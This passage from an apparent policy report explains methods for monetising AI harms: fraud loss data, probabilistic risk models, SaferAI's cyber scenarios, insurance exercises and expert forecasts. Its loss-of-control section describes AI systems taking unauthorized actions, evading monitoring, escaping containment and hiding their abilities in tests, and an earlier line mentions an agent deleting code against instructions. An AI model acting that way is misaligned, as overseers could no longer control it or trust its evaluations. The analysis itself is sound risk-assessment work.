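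The projection has been fairly accurate so far. Growth of 32 percent a year would have brought losses to $21.4 billion in 2025, close to the actual $20.9 billion. But this shows only that total fraud kept growing. Deloitte's more specific forecast looks too high. It put losses from AI-enabled email fraud at $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopt the technology aggressively. The FBI recorded $3.0 billion in losses from all business email compromise in 2025, of which $30 million came from complaints that mentioned AI.

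Forecasts from companies that sell security products or advice deserve particular suspicion. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm, predicted that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, around 9 percent of global output. It started from $6 trillion in 2021 and added 15 percent a year. Before using a forecast like this, an agency should find out where the starting figure came from and why the firm expected that rate of growth.

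### How much of the loss AI caused

Two questions determine the AI-attributable loss. One is how often criminals used AI, and the other is how much of the resulting loss would not have occurred without it:

**AI-attributable loss = total loss × share that involved AI × share of that which would not have occurred without AI**

An experiment with phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a malicious link, shows why the last term, the attributable share, is hard to estimate. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent such emails to 101 volunteers. Generic emails got 12 percent to click, while emails tailored to each person got 54 percent, whether human experts or AI had tailored them. If a criminal would otherwise have sent the generic version, AI accounts for 42 of the 54 percentage points, or 78 percent of the clicks. If the criminal would otherwise have hired an expert, AI adds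 no clicks but saves money and makes it possible to write to more people. The attributable share therefore depends on what criminals would have done without AI, which complaint forms don't record. Clicks are also only a rough guide to losses, because many people who click lose no money.

The following hypothetical case, with assumed percentages, shows how wide the range can be:

| Step | Low | High |
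|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Share that involved AI | 5%, or $1 billion | 30%, or $6 billion |
| Share of that which was impossible without AI | 20%, or $0.2 billion | 60%, or $3.6 billion |
| True losses as a multiple of reported losses | 2, giving $0.4 billion | 10, giving $36 billion |

The high result is 90 times the low one, although none of the individual ranges is extreme. Each end requires every input to be at its limit, so values near the middle are more likely. If 15 percent of losses involved AI, 40 percent of those losses could not have happened without it, and true losses were four times those reported, the result would be $4.8 billion. Uncertainty about the share of losses that involved AI widens the range the most, and is also the easiest to reduce, because investigators could examine a sample of cases.

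If the $500 million testing rule prevented 5 percent of this loss, its yearly benefit from lower fraud would be $20 million at the low end, $240 million with the middle values and $1.8 billion at the high end. But 5 percent is probably too high, because scammers can write emails and clone voices with older or open-weight models that the rule does not cover. An agency shouldn't use total fraud losses to justify a rule if it would prevent few of them.

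### When stolen money is not a social loss

Economists separate costs, which use up something of value, from *transfers*, which move money from one person to another, and Circular A-4 tells agencies to do the same. If a thief takes $10,000, the thief gains what the victim loses, so the total amount of money in society stays the same.

Theft still wastes resources because, as Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967, thieves spend time and money on stealing and other people spend time and money on stopping them. Suppose a scammer spends $3,000 on staff and equipment to take $10,000 from a victim. The victim then loses $600 worth of time dealing with the theft, and the bank spends $500 investigating it. If the stolen $10,000 is a transfer, the social cost is the sum of the other three amounts, $4,100, excluding the victim's distress.

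There are two good reasons to count the stolen money anyway. First, many economists argue that a cost-benefit analysis should ignore criminals' gains because society has no interest in protecting them. Britain's Home Office, for example, includes the value of stolen property in its estimates of the cost of crime. Second, an American assessment mainly counts effects on people in the United States, so money that goes to a thief abroad is a loss. This applies to much online fraud. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organizations based in Southeast Asia.

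If the scammer in the example is abroad, the cost to Americans is the $10,000 plus the $1,100 that the victim and the bank lose afterwards. Applying the same proportions to the hypothetical $36 billion gives a cost of about $15 billion if stolen money is a transfer and $40 billion if it is a loss. An agency should show both results because they differ so much. It should also recognize that some of the harm is not financial. The FBI reports that the Southeast Asian groups use trafficking victims as forced labor, which is a grave harm whether the stolen money is classified as a transfer or a loss.

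Estimates of cyberattack losses should also separate transfers from real costs. A ransom payment is a transfer, but the output lost when an attack shuts down a factory is a real cost. The company's lost sales overstate the cost to society if customers buy from a competitor or delay their purchases.

### Harms that leave few financial records

Some of the most serious harms hardly appear in loss data. In 2025 the FBI received 214 complaints that involved both AI and crimes against children. Their recorded losses totaled only $9,866, because the FBI counts financial losses, and sexual abuse and exploitation may cause none. Adults whose faces appear in fake sexual images can lose jobs or pay to have the images removed, but most of the harm is distress and humiliation. Researchers could estimate the monetary value of this harm from court awards, effects on health, or surveys of what people would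 pay to avoid it. They would also need to count the victims, but some never find out that the images exist.

Discrimination has measurable costs, such as lost wages and higher rents, but its victims often don't know it happened, because it usually shows up only when someone compares many decisions and a rejected applicant sees just one. Legal settlements give a few figures. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that its software had automatically rejected more than 200 older job applicants. That is about $1,800 per applicant, but a settlement reflects the strength of the case and the cost of a trial as well as the harm. Some people also wouldn't call a simple age filter AI.

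Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had talked at length with chatbots, but it is hard to establish whether the chatbots caused these deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been at risk without ChatGPT, and a chatbot might persuade some people to get help and make others worse. At a VSL of $10 million, 50 attributable deaths a year would be a loss of $500 million, as much as the testing rule costs. But an agency cannot work out from lawsuits whether chatbots cause 5 deaths a year or 500. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots, which would probably require data from the companies.

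If an agency has no sound value for one of these harms, a count of the people affected, or even a blank in the table, is better than a figure like the $9,866.

### What better data would take

In *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, Bagdoyan (2026) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, that at least 13 agencies work on scams without a common definition or a single estimate of total losses. IC3's complaint form has no box to indicate a scam, so analysts have to identify scams from what victims write. The GAO wants the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to agree on a definition, align their data and produce one estimate that allows for unreported cases.

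The FBI rejected the definition and the joint estimate. According to Bagdoyan, it argued that developing estimates would divert resources from law enforcement, that agencies with statistical duties were better placed to do the work, and that it could not force other agencies to accept a definition. The FTC objected that the Federal Reserve's proposed definition did not match the FTC's legal duties. The FBI's arguments are reasonable objections to putting it in charge, but a statistical agency could do the work if Congress paid for it.

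Even a perfect count of scams would not reveal AI's share. The following changes would help most with that:

- Complaint forms could ask whether the victim suspects AI, what kind, and why. This would separate a cloned voice from a fake investment in an AI company.
- Investigators could take a random sample of complaints, including untagged ones, and look for evidence of AI. If they found it in 20 percent of losses when victims had mentioned it in 4 percent, analysts would know how much to adjust the tag.
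- Banks and agencies could match their records to remove duplicates and to measure how often people report losses above $10,000, the biggest gap in the FTC's estimate.
- Researchers could compare places or periods in which criminals had different access to AI. For instance, if scam losses rose faster in languages that the early voice-cloning tools handled well, the difference would be some evidence of AI's effect.

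Incident trackers could also record the number of victims and the cost, even as a rough range. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, and trackers that adopted it could at least identify entries that describe the same event.

### Why these losses do not extrapolate to catastrophes

A rising curve is easy to extend too far. If the FBI's $893 million doubled every year, it would reach about $914 billion in ten years, close to the $1 trillion loss from the incident with 100,000 deaths in the earlier example. But that forecast would cover only fraud, and couldn't be used to judge whether anyone could use AI to build a biological weapon.

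Fraud losses are a poor guide to the risk of mass-casualty attacks, partly because the two are limited by different things. Fraud depends on how many people scammers can reach, how much money those people have and how quickly banks react, while an attack with a biological weapon depends on laboratory skills, materials and the intention to kill. AI could make one much easier without changing the other. Fraud also consists of a great many separate losses, so this year's total is a reasonable guide to next year's, but the average of those losses gives almost no information about a single catastrophic event.

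The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. If the annual probability were constant, three years without one would rule out only a probability above 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The probability is also unlikely to stay constant as the models improve.

Jackson emphasizes the wide range of harms between everyday losses and catastrophe. He expects AI agents to add to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", failures that Perrow argued are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Incidents well short of catastrophe could still add up to a very large cost, so an agency should estimate them as a separate harm. They can also provide limited help in estimating the risk of catastrophe. When an agent deletes a company's code despite instructions not to, investigators learn how a particular safeguard failed. With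 enough such cases, and a count of the times the safeguard worked, analysts could estimate its failure rate and use it as one step in a model of how a catastrophe might happen.

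## Building a probability from a model of how harm occurs

Analysts have no records of AI catastrophes to count, but they can break a possible catastrophe into steps and look for evidence on each one. In this approach, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, they list the sequences of events that could lead to a harm. For each sequence, they estimate how often it would start, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much damage it would do, then multiply the estimates.

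### Splitting a harm into factors

For a deliberate attack, the calculation usually has four factors:

**expected loss per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success**

Take a hypothetical kind of cyberattack that 20 criminal groups each attempt twice a year without AI. With AI, more groups have the necessary skills, each group works faster, and more attempts succeed:

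| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 |

The AI-attributable loss is $52 million a year. No single factor doubles, but the total more than triples because the increases multiply.

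An analyst can add a rule to the model at the step the rule changes. If the criminals have an 80 percent chance of getting around developers' safeguards, the baseline loss is $20 million plus 80 percent of $52 million, or $61.6 million. If the rule lowers that chance to 50 percent, the loss falls to $46 million and the yearly benefit is $15.6 million. The $500 million testing rule would need the same effect on about 32 harms of this size to cover its cost.

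Multiplying the first three factors gives the expected number of successful attacks per year. If that number is well below one, it is roughly the yearly probability of a successful attack. For example, if five groups each attempt a mass-casualty attack once every ten years, and each attempt has a 1-in-500 chance of success, the yearly probability is 5 × 0.1 × 0.002, or 0.1 percent, which matches the baseline assumed earlier for the incident that kills 100,000 people. For more frequent harms, if attacks occur independently, the probability of at least one success in a year is 1 − *e*^(−*n*), where *n* is the expected number of successes. Two expected successes a year give a probability of about 86 percent.

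The result is no more reliable than the numbers that go into it, but critics can see which ones they dispute. Someone who believes that 50 groups, not five, would try a mass-casualty attack can change that number and get a probability of about 1 percent. This helps an agency that has to show its reasoning to commenters and judges.

### How nuclear regulators put a price on accidents

Nuclear engineers developed the method to study accidents that had rarely or never happened. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity once in 25 years. Its backup generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, and staff then have a 1-in-10 chance of failing to restore power before the fuel melts. The yearly frequency of a meltdown by this route is 0.04 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 4 in a million.

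A *fault tree* works backward from a failure to its causes, and engineers could use one to find the 1-in-1,000 figure. If the plant has two generators, and each independently fails 1 time in 50, both fail 1 time in 2,500, or 4 in 10,000. A flood or contaminated fuel could also disable both at once, say 6 times in 10,000. The total is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000, and the shared causes account for more than half of it.

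The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) converts such frequencies into dollar values when it assesses a safety requirement. It multiplies the reduction in accident frequency by the total radiation dose the accident would give the public, measured in person-rems (one person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten). It values each person-rem at slightly over $5,000, which it gets by multiplying a VSL by the small risk of cancer and other serious harm from that dose. It then adds avoided property damage and other costs, and discounts the total over the plant's remaining life.

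Suppose a quarter of the meltdowns in the example release radiation, which makes the release frequency 1 in a million a year. Each release would cause a dose of 5 million person-rems and $50 billion in property damage. At $5,000 per person-rem, an upgrade that halved the frequency would be worth $12,500 a year in avoided radiation and $25,000 in avoided property damage. Over 20 years, the combined benefit has a present value of about $558,000 at 3 percent and $397,000 at 7 percent, so an upgrade costing $1 million would fail the cost-benefit test.

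The NRC faced this result after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Its staff found that filters on the emergency vents of certain American reactors would cost more than the benefits the staff could monetize. The staff recommended the filters anyway, citing benefits they could not quantify, but the commissioners chose not to require the filters.

The early history of the method also suggests that a model can help find weak points even when its overall probability estimate is doubtful. The NRC published the first full study of reactor accidents in 1975. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the approach was sound but that the study had badly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve and mistakes by operators. The 1975 study had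 identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk.

### What nuclear engineers have that AI analysts lack

Nuclear engineers know how a reactor works because people designed each part of it. They also have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, so they can use those failure rates to estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened.

AI developers have neither advantage. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that developers lack a complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training produces that logic by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data. A developer can observe how the model behaves in a laboratory, but it may behave differently elsewhere.

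Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements, such as a rule that a system must withstand a given accident however unlikely it is. They want AI regulators to use the same combination but acknowledge that developers cannot yet guarantee how a model will behave.

The nuclear precedent is weakest for deliberate attacks. The NRC excluded sabotage from the safety goals it set in 1986, and it requires plants to defend against a specified type of attacker without estimating how often such attacks will occur. Unlike equipment failures, attacks are timed to do the most damage, and attackers can change plans when defenses improve. Many of the AI harms that worry governments involve such attackers.

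### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed attempts to apply these techniques to AI. It published two papers on this work in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) tests it on cyberattacks.

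**Scenarios.** The researchers classified attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and how they work. The methodology paper's categories allow 560 combinations. After removing duplicates, unrealistic cases and attacks that AI would hardly affect, the researchers modeled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments.

They then used a public catalog of attacker behavior to divide each attack into stages, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at each one. Finer stages are easier to estimate, but Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed model can leave out routes that an expert would have considered, perhaps unconsciously, when judging the attack as a whole.

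**A baseline without AI.** For each scenario, the researchers estimated the yearly loss if attackers had no useful help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the calculation was:

**10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

The average ransom accounts for about a fifth of the damage per attack, and recovery costs account for the rest. An agency that treats ransoms as transfers could therefore still count most of the loss.

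Criminals don't publish their failure rates, so the researchers checked the baseline indirectly. The baseline implied that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they considered plausible. Extended to all ransomware groups, it implied about $600 million in ransoms worldwide, fairly close to an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. They also gave one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

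A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for AI models. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each selected task, they asked what an attacker could achieve with an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones. This links a benchmark result to the factors in the formula, so an analyst can update the loss estimate when a new model is tested.

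SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the effect of AI on the small-company ransomware scenario, discussed their answers and then revised them. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a low value, a high value and a confidence level.

Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. They had it answer as five fictional specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then reviewed the answers for implausible values.

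The researchers combine the estimates in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. The probability of success at each stage depends on the AI system's benchmark score and on success at the previous stage. If an attacker needs two techniques, the model multiplies their probabilities of success, *p* and *q*. If either technique is enough and the two are independent, the combined probability is *p* + *q* − *pq*. In that case, techniques that work 50 and 40 percent of the time give the attacker a 70 percent chance of success.

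They then used *Monte Carlo sampling*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Each time, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and calculates the yearly loss. The results of thousands of repetitions form a distribution. The 2003 Circular A-4 calls for this kind of calculation for the largest rules.

### What the cyber models found

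Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025 and with a system that could do every task on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. The October 2025 systems could do about 55 percent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 percent of the BountyBench tasks. With those systems, estimated losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing. Estimated losses generally rose again with the system that could do every task.

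No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. To divide the increase among the factors, the researchers took logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. By this method, in the hypothetical case with 20 groups, the number of actors and attempts each account for just under 32 percent of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for about 37 percent. A regulator could use such a breakdown to decide which factor a rule should target.

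In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable governments, AI appeared to reduce losses. The explanation in the language model's output was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the human-reviewed baselines, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very large losses. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

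The results for ransomware attacks on small companies, using the language model's estimates, show how wide the uncertainty is:

| Level of AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one, even though this crime is common and there are years of data on it. A model of an unprecedented attack would presumably have a wider range.

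The most likely loss with 2025 AI is $103 million, almost identical to the $102 million baseline, though the researchers calculated the two differently. AI could still have raised the average loss, which is the figure a cost-benefit analysis needs, because a few very large values can raise the average without changing the most likely value. For example, if a loss has a 90 percent chance of being $100 million and a 10 percent chance of being $2 billion, the most likely value is $100 million but the average is $290 million.

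The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase losses were much higher than the language model's, in some comparisons over ten times as high. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6 percent on average, but the language model's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. Nobody knows which estimates are more accurate, because there are no measured outcomes to compare them with. The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

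Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and the testing rule illustrates why. At the most likely value, eliminating all small-company ransomware would save about $103 million a year, far below the rule's $500 million cost. But at the 95th percentile, the rule would cover its cost by preventing only 29 percent of the loss. These losses are worldwide, so under the 2003 circular an agency would have to separate out the American share.

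The cyber models also leave out the step that the testing rule would change most, which is whether attackers get full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. The researchers assumed that they do, and that defenders do not adopt new protections in response. An agency would have to include both limits on access and new protections in its baseline. The researchers suggest multiplying the model's estimate by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, as in the example with 80 and 50 percent.

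### Pricing scenarios that have never happened

SaferAI started mostly with attacks that already happen. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper, proposes a way to find and price AI harms that nobody has yet imagined. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each kind of event might happen and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The scenario writers and underwriters work independently, so the people who invent a scenario do not also judge how likely it is.

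In the simplest version, decision-makers add up the expected losses from each type of event. With invented numbers:

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Average cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million |
| B | 0.1% | $200 billion | $200 million |
| C | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The total is $350 million. If the writers then think of a fourth scenario with a frequency of 0.1 percent and a cost of $300 billion, the total rises to $650 million. The estimate depends on how long the writers keep looking for scenarios. Underwriters also have to merge overlapping scenarios to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice.

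Detail can also mislead, because a more specific scenario is less likely to occur exactly as described, even though vivid details may make it feel more plausible. Underwriters should therefore estimate the frequency of the whole class of events that the scenario represents.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who co-wrote *Dark Speculation*, has since proposed a way to put part of the idea into practice. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls for the federal government to copy an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program that requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism coverage and has the government pay most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has run an annual "data call" to find out how large those losses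 could be.

The Treasury invents an attack and specifies details such as the location and the buildings affected. Each insurer calculates what it would have to pay, and a contractor adds up the results and removes the companies' names. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Modeled losses in another scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. Nearly all insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

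An AI version could work well for estimating the cost of an event. Insurers know what they cover and where, so adding up their answers gives an industry total rather than an average of opinions. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that much of this knowledge would carry over to AI, since a cyberattack on a cloud provider causes similar damage whether or not the attackers used AI.

But the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened, so an agency learns the size of the loss from their answers but not its probability. This weakens Carpenter and colleagues' claim that the exercise would calm exaggerated fears of AI by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. A data call would do that only if insurers also had to estimate likelihood, and underwriters would have little evidence for those estimates because they lack the data on the frequency and size of AI losses that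 they would normally use to set prices. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes this gap and proposes a national database of AI incidents to fill it.

Insured losses also differ from the losses that belong in an impact assessment. For a 2024 scenario involving a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, the Treasury let insurers assume that claims for injured workers would cover only medical expenses. If insurers paid $500,000 for each death, 1,000 deaths would add $500 million to their losses, but an agency using a VSL of $10 million would count $10 billion for the same deaths. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, far beyond anything the terrorism exercise has covered.

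### Missing scenarios

Adding up the nine cyber scenarios would not give the total cyber risk from AI. Murray and colleagues narrowed each scenario to make it easier to estimate, and they favored types of attack that had happened before. They also assumed that no attacker succeeds by a route outside the model. A model can include a "leak" term for such routes, but they set it to zero for simplicity. The scenarios may also overlap. In one, criminals steal passwords that others use for ransomware attacks, and another scenario could include some of the same losses.

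Multipliers don't work for a new kind of attack that nobody attempts today, because the baseline number of actors is zero. Analysts instead have to guess how many people would try the attack once AI made it possible, which is harder than estimating how much AI helps criminals who are already active.

The model can also leave out rare, very large losses. The SaferAI experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, not for the worst single attack. Murray and colleagues think separate estimates of extreme losses would be more accurate, since people struggle to account for such losses when they estimate an average.

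### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can badly understate the risk if the steps have a common cause. Suppose an attack has three stages, and each succeeds against half of all companies. If the stages are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. But suppose each stage works 90 percent of the time against the half of companies with weak security, and 10 percent of the time against the half with strong security. The average for each stage is still 50 percent, but the full attack succeeds 36.5 percent of the time, nearly three times as often.

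At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded backup generators at several reactors, so the failures were not independent. SaferAI's method accounts for some dependence of this kind by making each stage depend on the one before and on the AI system's ability. It does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became easier.

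Errors in the estimates can be correlated too. If each of four factors could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, a reasonable range for the product is a factor of nine either way (3 raised to the square root of 4). But if an expert overestimates all four by a factor of three, the product is 81 times too high.

### When benchmarks mislead

Once every leading model can do all the tasks in a benchmark, the scores no longer show which model is more dangerous, and analysts need harder tests and new expert estimates.

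High scores may not mean more successful attacks, either. A hacking competition has no defenders watching for intruders, and neither of SaferAI's benchmarks measures the ability to deceive people. The researchers linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but they doubt that either benchmark is very informative about ransoms.

Later evidence could show whether the models are right. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and actual losses barely change, analysts have good reason to revise it. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before *uplift studies*, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. They also suggest checking predictions against security companies' attack records. Those records would be harder to interpret because AI models and criminals' methods change at the same time.

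### Loss of control

In loss-of-control scenarios, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can no longer stop it. Murray and colleagues believe their method could apply to these scenarios because the scenarios also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. For instance, an analyst could estimate the chance that a model attempts an unauthorized action, that monitoring misses the attempt, that containment fails, and that the result is catastrophic.

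The four factors fit this case poorly. There is no baseline without AI, and it is unclear what counts as an actor or an attempt. A developer may run a million copies of a model, but the copies share the same flaws, so a million safe runs are much weaker evidence of safety than a million independent trials would be. The steps are also likely to be correlated, because a model capable enough to escape containment may also be good at avoiding detection.

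Some steps can still be measured. Developers can test how often a monitoring system catches deliberately planted misbehavior, and an analyst can use the failure rate in the model. But an AI system might perform worse in tests than it could, either because the testers did not draw out its full abilities or because it was hiding them. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once analysts include it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the tests understate a model's abilities, and the risk is 50 times higher in that case, then that case accounts for about 85 percent of the expected loss. An agency would then learn more from checking the tests than from refining any other number in the model.

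## Using expert surveys and forecasts as probabilities

An agency can ask specialists for an overall probability instead of building one step by step. Researchers have run several large surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI risk, but most of the results do not fit an impact assessment because they estimate how likely a disaster is and not how much a particular safeguard would change that likelihood. The main exception is a study of epidemics, whose results come close to estimating how much a safeguard would reduce the risk.

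### When agencies accept expert judgment

The 2003 Circular A-4 allows agencies to fill gaps in their data with *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists. In 2006, the EPA had 12 specialists estimate how much death rates would fall if fine-particle pollution were reduced, and used their answers to show the uncertainty in its benefit estimates. Specialists on AI catastrophe have much less evidence to interpret than the decades of health studies available to the EPA's specialists, so critics will look harder at how an agency obtained their answers.

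An expert elicitation needs a question that everyone reads the same way. For the $500 million testing rule, the agency could ask for the probability that a highly capable AI model materially contributes to a single incident in the United States in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. It would ask this twice, first assuming that existing laws and voluntary safeguards continue, then assuming that the rule is also in force. The agency should choose the specialists by published criteria, include people who disagree with each other, and record the specialists' financial interests and how many people declined to take part.

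The agency also needs to test the experts' *calibration*. Experts are well calibrated if the events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. An analyst can test this by asking questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. If an expert gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and only five of them do, the ranges are too narrow and the analyst can give that expert less weight.

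The experts should answer privately, write down their reasons, read the other answers and then have a chance to revise. The agency should publish the combined figure and the individual answers, without names if necessary, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, as OMB's information-quality guidelines require for influential numbers.

### Epidemic forecasts with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of whether large language models (LLMs) could help people cause epidemics. The institute questioned 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Its main question was the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change under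 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under different safeguards. The median specialist gave these answers:

| Assumption | Probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines several safeguards. AI companies keep their most capable models' weights private and block *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA must screen their customers and orders.

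An agency can calculate an effect size from the last two rows, where the safeguards cut the probability from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, a reduction of 68 percent. At the earlier value of $1 trillion for 100,000 deaths, the benefit in 2028 would be 0.85 percent of that sum, or $8.5 billion.

The $8.5 billion benefit is 17 times the cost of the testing rule, but the agency could not claim all of it. That amount applies only if AI has given half of non-experts this ability. If the chance of that by 2028 is 10 percent, and the safeguards do nothing otherwise, the expected benefit falls to $850 million. The rule would not require anyone to screen DNA orders, so if the measures at AI companies account for half of the effect, the benefit is $425 million, slightly less than the rule's cost. The agency would also have to count only American deaths, which would lower the figure further. However, 100,000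 deaths is only the threshold, and the average epidemic above it would kill more, which would raise the benefit.

Respondents may also treat an assumption as evidence that other things have changed. For example, a government might require DNA screening only after a near miss, so respondents told to assume screening may conclude that the world has become more dangerous. Their estimates will then make screening look less effective than it is. An agency can reduce this problem by telling respondents to hold everything else constant.

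### What 272 experts meant by a 10 percent chance

The most quoted numbers of 2026 come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a Delphi study whose participants saw one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks within their expertise, so each of the 24 risks received ratings from between 34 and 163 people. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

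On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under "business as usual". The highest figures were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. In a second scenario, where governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, both figures fell to 12 percent, and all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more.

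No agency could use the drop from 21.5 to 12 percent, a relative reduction of 44 percent, as the estimated effect of a particular rule. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also did not ask which measures would work. Their business-as-usual scenario is a poor baseline for an impact assessment because it leaves out any new safeguards that companies would adopt without a rule.

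A "catastrophe" in this study is also hard to value in money. The term covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial damage, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy. At $10 million per death, 1 million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. If one expert pictured a very expensive cyberattack and another pictured a pandemic, both could answer 20 percent and mean expected losses that differ by a factor of 100.

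The University of Queensland (2026) announced the result as at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over five years. The experts never gave a combined probability, which depends on how far the risks overlap. With 18 risks at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent and 10 percent if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a combined figure, since the outcomes are probably correlated.

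Saeri and colleagues also note that many risk management frameworks, such as those for dam safety, would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The MIT Sloan School of Management featured this comparison prominently in its summary. But dam engineers can inspect the structure and consult records of past failures, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

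### Converting a multi-year probability into a yearly one

The core formula needs a probability for each year. If *P* is the chance of at least one event in *n* years, and the risk is the same every year, then:

**yearly probability = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)**

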